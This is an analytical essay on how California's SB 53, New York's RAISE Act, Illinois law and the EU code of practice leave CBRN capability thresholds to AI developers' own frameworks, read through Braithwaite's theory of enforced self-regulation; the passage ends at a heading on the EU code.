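# Enforced self-regulation as the legal model for defining prohibited AI weapons assistance

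## How frontier AI law came to rely on rules that developers write

Companies that build the most capable AI models train them to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules that give legal force to the safety measures that include these refusals. The rules name the harm governments want to prevent, but each company decides when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection against misuse. The company must set this threshold in a written document, and governments can penalise it for not following that document. Scholars of regulation call this arrangement enforced self-regulation.

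OpenAI, for example, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its "frontier AI framework" under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of weapons-related ability. A model reaches the second tier if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI, rather than a legislature, wrote that test and chose the novice standard, the 2021 baseline and the word "meaningful".

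### Models, thresholds and refusals

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. Legislators need a definition that is easier to measure. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

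Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats get unequal attention. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and it prioritizes biological testing because it expects the worst outcomes there. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material and classified knowledge, which a chatbot cannot provide, and the company adds that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting.

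A refusal occurs when a deployed model declines a request or the system around it blocks the answer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed two ways to produce refusals in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023): training the model to decline harmful requests, and running a classifier, a separate model that checks users' prompts and the model's replies for harmful content. The refusal line is the boundary between requests that are answered and those that are refused.

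A capability threshold, which people often confuse with the refusal line, concerns what a model could do for someone if it had no safeguards. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards, which include refusals and security against theft of the model. The threshold and the refusal line can therefore change independently. In 2023 Anthropic judged that its then-current model, Claude 2, fell short of the threshold for catastrophic misuse, but it still trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A model well past the threshold can still answer most questions about biology. The law requires a developer to write down how it judges and manages catastrophic risk, and the refusal line appears in that document only as one of the measures the developer describes.

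Developers usually define weapons thresholds by uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. The amount of uplift therefore depends on which tools are in the baseline. Anthropic used search engines and textbooks and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise, each firm could cite a rival's dangerous model as a reason to release its own. OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, has a similar effect.

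### The voluntary frameworks

Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, took effect on 19 September 2023. The company drew on a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, and modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each "AI Safety Level" pairs a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions a model with those abilities requires. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. It acknowledged that the biosafety analogy was imperfect, because the top biosafety levels cover organisms that exist, while the higher AI levels concerned systems that nobody had built. It therefore defined only the next level up and promised to define each further level before reaching it.

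In that policy, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 later set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California thus replaced the industry's first threshold with a much lower one, but it left companies the harder task of deciding when a model makes such harm likely enough to act on.

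OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it called a living document for tracking, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. Both policies were voluntary, and the developers could rewrite them.

Governments became involved at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

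The Seoul text is worded more cautiously on who decides. Companies were to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They were also to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public took part in judging whether the framework was adequate, so a company that consulted none of them could comply by saying so.

Some of those who welcomed the commitments saw them as a step toward law. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical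 weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Such thresholds would have been public limits from the start, but the legislation that followed built on the companies' frameworks instead.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California was already trying to make such promises binding. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in late August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train.

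This bill also relied on a document that the developer writes, a "safety and security protocol". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzing a June draft in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the required risk assessments as broadly in line with what developers already claimed to do, and denied that the bill set up a licensing regime. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the governor, summarized most of the safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

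The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have held developers to a standard they did not write, in addition to their own protocols. It required them to take reasonable care and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", a term that covered the creation or use of a CBRN weapon resulting in mass casualties. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how faithfully the developer followed its protocol, how good the protocol was, and how it compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. A developer that fully followed its own protocol could therefore still have lost if the protocol was poor.

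SB 53 has no counterpart to this. As Singer and Phillips-Robins describe it, the law does not specify what standards or methods a framework must contain, and once a company has laid them out, it must follow them. For the question of who draws the line, I would put this difference well ahead of the others, which are nonetheless substantial. SB 1047 would also have required:

- a yearly audit by an independent outsider, beginning in 2026;
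- the ability to shut down completely a model's training and every copy under the developer's control;
- identity checks by cloud companies on customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model;
- a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with a seat for an expert in CBRN weapons, to approve the regulations that would update which models the law covered.

SB 1047 would also have carried heavier penalties than SB 53. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even so, SB 1047 gave the board no power to approve or reject a developer's protocol, so any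 public judgment of where the developer drew the line would have come later, in court.

Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and so put stringent standards on even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He agreed that regulation was needed, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad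 actors.

The governor's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that confines most of its duties to even fewer companies. SB 53 did drop SB 1047's outside standard of care, its shutdown requirement and its checks on cloud customers. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, critics had attacked SB 1047 over new liability, shutdown and the cloud rules. Those objections explain the content of SB 53 much better than the governor's complaint about size does.

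### "Trust but verify"

After demanding evidence, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study. Their working group published it on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Under the motto "trust but verify", the report set out principles for legislators, which were to draw on the industry's expertise, make companies publish what they know, and have independent people check it. It did not endorse any particular bill.

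The case for trusting developers to write the rules rested on the state of the science. Developers know the most about their own models. Methods for testing those models were still "nascent and ad hoc", and there was no common standard for measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a person can do. A legislature that wanted to set an uplift threshold by statute in 2025 would have had no agreed unit for it.

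Bommasani and colleagues used the examples of tobacco and oil to support the other half of the motto. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid to keep the public in doubt, and oil companies modelled global warming accurately while calling it speculative. The group was careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. But it concluded from the tobacco case that transparency alone is insufficient, since a company can publish and still distort, and that someone independent has to validate industry's claims.

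The report also updated the evidence on weapons. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The companies deserve credit for publishing these serious warnings, but they had based them on their own measurements and thresholds. As a result, much of the evidence the state needed to act on weapons risk was already framed in the industry's terms.

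Within weeks of the report, on 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53, until then a narrower bill, around it. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he explained that the new requirements "codify" voluntary agreements that leading developers had already made, to create a level playing field. Legislators later weakened the bill's provisions for verification. An earlier version required third-party audits for some systems, but they removed that requirement before the final vote. They kept public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

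Four sets of rules now follow this pattern. Under the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, a developer writes a Safety and Security Framework with its own tests for when a model's risk is acceptable. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed at the end of September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Legislators had by then agreed to what City & State New York (2025) described as essentially a rewrite based on the California law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that adds yearly outside audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says these audits will check companies against their own standards. The framework and audit duties start only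 in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the states' laws as a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models everywhere. A few employees of one company can therefore set a threshold that governs what people across the country, and well beyond it, may ask of an AI model.

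Elected legislators chose which harm to address and set penalties for companies that ignore their own rules. They left the threshold to developers, and in the American states no public body has to approve it. It is unclear whether legal backing makes a developer's threshold a public rule.

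## Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation

The idea that a state could punish a company for breaking the company's own rules comes from the study of corporate crime. John Braithwaite, a criminologist at the Australian Institute of Criminology, spent four years on research that included interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies. He became convinced that governments could never pay for enough inspectors to police business directly. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), he proposed that companies write the rules and do most of the inspecting, while the state kept a veto over the rules and the power to prosecute.

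Companies' own inspectors often saw more than government inspectors did. At one Australian drug plant, a team of three from the American headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. A company could also slip weak samples into a production run to test whether its laboratory would catch them, which government inspectors had no legal power to do.

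But a company that is able to police itself may not want to. Braithwaite thought a voluntary programme would stop violations that cost a company money, and even a few that were profitable in the short term, but that companies would commonly ignore advice that cost them more than that.

### The steps of the model

A hypothetical paint factory beside a river stores solvents that could leak into the water. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the government orders the factory to write rules for its own tanks, drains and staff. The factory sends them to an environmental agency, which approves them or returns them for revision if they are too lax. Anglers, neighbours and campaign groups can comment before the agency decides. Once the rules are in force, the factory's own compliance unit does most of the inspecting. Government inspectors mainly check that unit's independence from management and how many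 offenders the company has disciplined, but they also make some spot checks of the factory. If the factory breaks its rules, the state can prosecute.

If the head of compliance tells the managers to replace a corroded tank and they refuse, she must report the refusal to the agency, and she commits a crime if she does not. Braithwaite expected most managers to find it cheaper to replace the tank. In return, the compliance unit's routine reports stay confidential as long as management follows its advice.

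Braithwaite called the resulting rules "privately written and publicly ratified". By ratification he meant approval, since the public agency in his model could reject a firm's rules or require changes. Ratification can also mean something weaker, in which the state gives legal force to a rule it has no power to reject. Distinguishing "approval" from "ratification" helps in discussions of AI law.

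The legislature would first set a minimum standard, limiting what the agency could approve. Braithwaite suggested that a law for coal mines could require the agency to run its approvals so as to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. A pollution law could define a level of ecological threat that was intolerable in all circumstances. Public authorities would thus act twice before anyone broke a rule, first when the legislature set the standard and again when the agency decided whether a company's rules met it.

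Braithwaite's main illustration of why companies should write their own rules was accounting. Most countries required "true and fair" accounts, a phrase so vague that an accused company could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its books. A single detailed code would have been no better, since it could not suit both a backyard business and a multinational. Rules written for one company could be short and exact, so a court could tell when the company had broken them. The company could also change them quickly, because the change would set no precedent for other firms. Braithwaite also thought managers would find it harder to dismiss a rule as stupid if they had written it.

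He found no scheme in 1982 that contained the whole model, but parts of it were common. Airlines wrote the operating procedures for each new route, and aviation authorities approved them. American mine operators wrote plans for supporting their mine roofs, and the government approved those. When Vanhoose Coal departed from its approved plan and a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison.

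Another of Braithwaite's examples looks more like the American AI laws than his own model does. Companies that stored oil had to write a spill prevention plan that followed agency guidelines, and they faced civil penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from it. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred. Until then, a professional engineer's certificate was enough. He remarked that the agency had in this respect gone beyond his proposal, since it was enforcing private rules that no public body had ratified.

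### The enforcement pyramid and tripartism

A decade later, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, fitted the model into a general theory of how regulators should deal with firms. They pictured an agency's sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at its wide base. An inspector who finds a leaking tank at the paint factory first tries to persuade the managers to fix it. If they stall, the agency sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, prosecutes, shuts the factory temporarily, and finally revokes its licence. Most cases end at persuasion because managers know that refusing will lead to harsher sanctions.

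Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. An agency whose only sanction is closure is weak in practice, because nobody believes it will close a factory over a small leak. But if the maximum penalty is too low, a bold firm may decide that a serious breach is worth the penalty. SB 53 seems to have this problem, because its maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to fall under most of the law's duties.

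Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. Voluntary self-regulation is at the base, and enforced self-regulation is the next level. The two levels above are rules that the government writes itself, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment. An industry has reason to make enforced self-regulation work because the government could move further up the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite did not present enforced self-regulation as the best approach, or even as desirable in most circumstances.

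The pyramids protect the public against firms that exploit a lenient agency, but not against officials who do not want to escalate to tougher enforcement. The wide discretion they give those officials also makes capture easier, meaning that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky, found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms, and avoid prosecuting them, when they regulated a small number of companies in a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many of those inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite saw a dilemma, because these conditions let the two sides learn to trust each other but also let a company win over or bribe an inspector. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors or narrowing their discretion, also destroy that trust.

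Their solution was tripartism, which makes a public interest group a full third party to regulation. At the paint factory, an anglers' association would receive all the information the agency has, take part in negotiations between the agency and the factory, and have the same right as the agency to sue or prosecute. A captured agency could no longer suppress a case, because the anglers could take it to court themselves or criticize the officials for doing nothing. The anglers might be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the role. A group that grew too close to the factory would then risk being replaced.

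They admitted that their case for tripartism was purely theoretical, and they hoped for credible watchdogs more than for equal partners. A regulator of frontier AI deals with very few firms, so the risk of capture is high and a third party would be especially valuable. But tripartism would be even harder to apply to weapons risk, because the third party would have to see what the regulator sees, and some of that evidence is classified or would be dangerous to publish. A group with security clearances could fill that role, though outsiders would then struggle to tell whether it was doing its job.

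### The weaknesses the authors conceded

Braithwaite listed nine weaknesses in his proposal, and the 1992 book added a tenth, that direct government monitoring is sometimes more efficient, particularly for small firms. He thought most of these weaknesses were manageable. Companies would face delay and paperwork. Courts might be reluctant to treat private rules as law, and law might lose moral force if every company had different rules. Managers might lack the authority to make their staff comply, though Braithwaite thought legal backing would help.

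He worried more about the work of reviewing every company's rules, since an agency might face thousands of sets. His evidence from mining was fairly reassuring. Officials could approve most plans in a couple of working days, though an innovative plan could take up to thirty. This objection hardly applies to frontier AI because there are only a handful of safety frameworks, even though each would probably take thirty working days or much longer to review.

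Other concessions matter more for AI. One is that rules for a single company attract less scrutiny than general ones. National campaigners who would fight a weak national pollution standard will not notice a weak permit for one paint factory. Braithwaite replied that this depends on the subject. Miners care a lot about the plan for their own mine's roof, and local protests had made the American mine safety agency reverse some of its approvals. But he wanted the limit on coal dust in the air to be national and non-negotiable, and said a mine that could not meet it "should go out of business".

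Companies would also write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and their lawyers would spend more time on the wording than any official could. Braithwaite wrote that "there can be no satisfactory answer to this criticism", except that businesses find ways around every system of control. He suspected that short rules for one company would be no easier to evade than long rules for all companies, but he left that question to research.

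Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the compliance unit's independence. He had seen tough units win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety, but he accepted that no set of guarantees could remove every threat to their independence, because managers who lose control of a unit's budget can still refuse its travel requests and give it the worst offices.

Critics might say that enforced self-regulation gives lawmaking power to organisations as powerful as governments but without voters, a danger that Justice Louis Brandeis had called "industrial absolutism". Of the objections Braithwaite considered, this one bears most directly on who should decide what AI assistance is prohibited, and he dismissed it most quickly. He answered that companies already make and enforce rules for their employees, and that his scheme would at least subject those rules to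 the veto of a democratic government. This answer depends on the veto, so it is not available to a state that enforces developers' rules without the power to reject them.

### Regulating technology, performance or management

Two decades after Braithwaite's article, Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, described the same practice by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. A regulator worried about solvent in the river could order a paint factory to install double-walled tanks, which is technology-based regulation and governs what the factory does. The regulator could instead limit how much solvent reaches the water, which is performance-based regulation and governs the result. Or the regulator could require the factory to study how leaks might happen, write a plan to prevent them, follow the plan and keep improving it. This is management-based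 regulation, which intervenes while the factory is still planning.

Coglianese and Lazer note that management-based regulation resembles what Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation. The main difference for this report is that, in their account, only some management-based rules require a regulator to approve the firm's plan. Another difference is that a management-based rule may require only that the firm plan properly, whereas enforced self-regulation turns the contents of the plan into law for that firm.

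American food safety rules require a meat plant to have a safety plan, but the Department of Agriculture does not have to approve it beforehand. The plant must identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set its own limit for each point, monitor those limits and decide in advance what to do when it exceeds one. The department can later find the plan inadequate, and the plant is in violation if it ships contaminated food.

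A developer chooses the capability threshold at which it must act, much as the meat plant chooses its own limits. The meat plant, however, must also meet a public standard that it did not write. SB 1047 would have held AI developers to such a standard, but SB 53 does not.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, regulating management makes sense when firms differ a lot from one another and the regulator would find the results hard to monitor. If all paint factories were alike, the government could prescribe one good tank. If it could easily trace solvent in the river to its source, it could set a limit and let the factories decide how to meet it. Planning rules make sense when neither is possible. Their drawback is that the regulator must then judge what counts as "good management", a phrase Coglianese and Lazer concede is ambiguous.

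### Related arrangements

Several other schemes also let businesses write the rules. The simplest is voluntary self-regulation, in which the paint factory publishes a policy on leaks and can abandon it at any time. The AI companies' early frameworks were voluntary in this sense.

In co-regulation, as Ayres and Braithwaite use the term, a trade association writes a code for its whole industry and the government oversees or approves it. Their example is an Australian code for supermarket checkout scanners, under which customers got an item free if they found that the scanner had charged the wrong price. The retailers' association negotiated the code with the Trade Practices Commission and consumer groups, and individual shops did not write their own rules.

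The government can go further and give an industry body the legal power to police its members. Under a 1934 law, the National Association of Securities Dealers inspected American brokers for violations of federal rules. It inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the government inspected 5.5 percent of non-member dealers in 1969. This arrangement would give the paint factory's competitors power over it, which has troubled American courts. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers fix prices, wages and hours for their industry. Braithwaite noted that courts have been more tolerant where the government kept the final say. Enforced self-regulation doesn't give competitors this power, since the factory's rules bind only the factory. But those rules still affect people downstream, much as an AI model's refusals affect its users.

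Meta-regulation is a looser term that covers many of the same arrangements. The legal scholar Christine Parker uses it for "the regulation of self-regulation". In *The Open Corporation*, Parker (2002) argued that, to keep democratic control over corporate action, law and regulators should concentrate far more on supervising how companies govern themselves. Usage varies. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, treats meta-regulation and management-based regulation as names for much the same strategy, while *What is meta-regulation?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the subject, identifies the best-known form as one in which a business develops its own rules and submits them to a regulator for approval.

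All of these writers would want the regulator to keep checking on the paint factory after telling it to have a policy. Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes a government that directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate. Coglianese harshly criticized a book that used Australian electricity regulation as a test of meta-regulation. He wrote that the regulators in it were passive and weak, so the book had documented "regulatory abdication" instead. The distinction is fair, but it can let the theory's defenders disown any scheme that fails. It is safer to decide beforehand what powers the regulator must have.

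### Do the conditions hold for weapons assistance?

The fullest argument for applying this approach to AI is *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum. They object to the common demand for "guardrails", meaning fixed rules about how to build AI or what it may do. They argue that AI tools vary too much in purpose, internal design and training, and change too fast, for such rules to work. The harms range from car crashes to biased hiring, and a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists more than 1,000 risks. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each firm to keep its AI on a "leash" by identifying what could go wrong, testing for it, documenting the results and having people monitor the AI after release.

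They would allow oversight to vary in strictness. A firm whose tools have caused trouble before might face more frequent monitoring, wider disclosure of test results, or a requirement that a regulator approve its management plan. They also accept some fixed rules where a risk is well specified. For example, the law could require a chatbot to give information about a crisis line when someone asks it how to harm themselves.

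This case is persuasive for AI in general, but weapons assistance is only a small part of AI. The regulated firms are few, they make broadly the same kind of product, and the harm is the same whichever company's model contributes to it. Coglianese and Lazer's first condition, that firms differ, therefore holds only in part. Developers differ in how they train, test and release their models, which is a good reason to let each design its own safeguards. It is a much weaker reason to let each decide how dangerous a model may become before those safeguards are compulsory, because a developer's circumstances don't explain why the public should accept more risk from its model than from a competitor's.

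The condition about measurement is much better satisfied. Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that a regulator can learn almost nothing from a year without one about whether a developer's precautions work. Uplift would be more useful to measure, but the California working group found in 2025 that there was no common standard for measuring it. Refusals are easier to measure, because an agency could put the same set of prohibited requests to every model and count how many each one answers. A performance rule for refusals is therefore at least conceivable, though passing such a test would not prove that a model was safe against a skilled and patient user.

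So the theory supports developers' control over safeguards more firmly than over thresholds. Braithwaite would let each mine operator write its own roof plan but wanted one national limit for dust. A capability threshold seems more like the dust limit, but the main obstacle to treating it the same way is that uplift, unlike dust, has no agreed unit of measurement. If researchers develop a reliable measure of uplift, much of the case for letting each company set its own threshold will disappear.

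Coglianese and Lazer also took the purpose of a regulation as given, asking how well firms' plans would serve a public goal and leaving aside whether the benefits were worth the cost. Their theory therefore gives firms no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. A defender of SB 53 could reply that the legislature did set the goal, by defining catastrophic risk, and that a developer's threshold is only a means of meeting it. The strength of that reply depends on how much discretion the statutory definition leaves to developers. If two developers could set very different thresholds and both comply, developers are partly deciding how much risk the public should bear.

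Coglianese and Crum say that good results are never guaranteed, and that without continuing oversight firms may simply "go through the motions", producing the required analyses as a formality. Someone has to audit the firms, and an auditor can do little unless the firm discloses how it trained and tested its model. Coglianese and Crum leave open whether that information should go only to regulators or to everyone. Coglianese and Nash were more skeptical in the earlier *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, where they thought such management-based strategies unlikely to produce results reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

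### A checklist for the AI laws

Braithwaite's full model demands a good deal more than rules that a firm writes and the state enforces, and tripartism adds rights for outsiders. For any of the AI laws, the questions to ask are these:

- Must each developer write its own rules, and does the law specify what they have to cover?
- Has the legislature set a minimum standard for those rules, beyond naming the harm they should prevent?
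- Can a public body reject the rules or send them back, both at the start and whenever the developer changes them?
- Can outsiders comment before the rules take effect, see what the regulator sees, and go to court if the regulator does nothing?
- Must the developer have a compliance unit that is independent of management and has to report to the regulator when management overrules it?
- Does a public agency audit that unit and carry out some inspections of its own?
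- Can the state punish a developer for breaking its rules, with penalties that rise until compliance is the cheaper choice?

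## What the laws define and what they leave to developers

None of the four sets of rules directly forbids an AI model from helping someone make a weapon. The public part of each describes the harm and lists the subjects that the developer's document must cover. The developer decides nearly everything needed to apply that description to a particular model, such as how much help is too much, how to test for it, and what to do if a model fails the test.

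### How California defines the harm

SB 53 is about what the legislature called catastrophic risk. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a weapons risk has to meet five conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
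- That activity would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

The last condition can instead be that a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that it escapes the control of its developer or user.

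This definition sets exact numbers but leaves some terms open. Legislators defined "property", "deploy" and "model weight", but not "expert-level", "material" or "serious injury". "Expert-level assistance" could mean help as good as an expert adviser would give, or help that lets the person who receives it do an expert's work. A model that corrects a beginner's mistakes might help the beginner achieve an expert's result without giving any advice that would impress an expert. This help meets the definition only under the second reading. A developer has to choose a reading before it can design a test, but SB 53 does not require it to disclose its choice.

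The statute also doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as "material". One developer might act only when the yearly chance that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack reaches 1 in 1,000, while another acts at 1 in 100,000. The text does not rule out either choice, though the first developer tolerates a hundred times as much risk. Because the legislature's goal is this loose, developers still have considerable say in how much risk the public bears.

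Legislators also excluded three things from the definition. The most important is information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The second is lawful activity of the federal government, so a federal laboratory could use a model for lawful defence research without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The text does not mention contractors, state agencies or foreign governments. The third is harm that a model causes together with other software when the model did not contribute materially. This exclusion seems to add little to the main definition.

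### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker uses a model's expert-level help to release a chemical weapon, and 40 people die. Those deaths alone fall below the threshold, but serious injuries also count, so eleven seriously injured survivors would bring the total to 51, which is enough to meet it. Property damage above $1 billion would also be enough. Because the definition concerns a risk, the developer should have considered beforehand how many people such an attack could foreseeably harm, which may be far more than 40.

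The actual toll matters more for reporting. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. For weapons assistance, the relevant kind of incident is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. A developer could argue that an attack with 40 victims does not qualify and so need not be reported.

If the police arrest the plotters before they hurt anyone, the developer has new evidence that the risk is foreseeable, and it should take that evidence into account under its framework. But because no harm occurred, there is probably no incident to report. This looks like a gap, because a report of a foiled plot would warn the regulator before anyone is hurt. The EU code handles near misses better. If one materially undermines a developer's case that its model is acceptably safe, the developer must update the model report it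 gives to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models.

The exclusion for public information covers facts found in a library, so if a model repeats a textbook page, the risk from that page does not count. A model's answer is harder to classify when the model has gathered facts from forty books, discarded the wrong ones and arranged the rest for a particular reader. Every fact is public, but the arrangement may not exist in similar form elsewhere. The exclusion covers only information, while the main definition also covers assistance, so advice about a user's own failed attempt would probably stay within the definition even if every fact in it were in print.

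A developer could interpret the exclusion much more favorably to itself by testing only whether the model's answers contain unpublished information. But it could not cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. On this point, the legislature turned the baseline that Anthropic had chosen for itself in 2023 into a general rule.

The definition works worst when a model gives modest help to many people. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent. If a model's beginner-level advice raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success rises nearly tenfold, to about 9.5 percent. Yet on the most natural reading of the definition, nobody has received expert-level assistance. A developer could avoid this result by judging help by its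 effect, but the statute does not require that.

The single-incident condition also leaves out harm that adds up across smaller incidents. Twenty attacks that each kill five people cause 100 deaths, but if none of them could foreseeably have harmed more than 50 people, there was no catastrophic risk under the definition.

Help with conventional explosives is the clearest example of what SB 53 leaves to developers. A person who builds a truck bomb with a model's help and kills 200 people has not made a CBRN weapon. The other two kinds of incident do not apply either, because the model neither acted without human oversight nor escaped control. Legislators therefore drew this line by the type of weapon, even where the number of victims is the same. A developer may still train its model to refuse questions about bombs, but SB 53 gives that refusal no legal backing.

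### What a California framework has to contain

Section 22757.12 of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that covers its frontier models. The duties to implement and comply with the framework make it legally binding.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to incidents, and managing the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for determining whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature added only that these thresholds may have several tiers.

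The word "approaches" sets a weak requirement. A framework might meet it by explaining how the company sets thresholds, without stating what they are. Similarly, a developer has to describe its approach to using outside testers, but that approach could be to use very few or none.

SB 53 also does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. If the developer promises in its framework to hold back any model above a certain threshold until particular safeguards are in place, the duty to comply with the framework makes that promise enforceable. Without such a promise, SB 53 does not stop the release, whatever the test results. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to recommend promising less. In its findings at the start of the act, the legislature wrote that collective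 safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no later section requires due care.

The laws barely address which requests a model should refuse. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on the model's use. Terms of service that prohibit weapons development would seem to meet this requirement. The developer does not have to publish which requests the model declines or how often it declines them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

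Developers may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full version for five years, but they do not have to send the state an unredacted copy of the framework. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a company tests for weapons knowledge could help an attacker. However, the state may be enforcing a rule that nobody outside the company has read in full.

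### The EU code of practice

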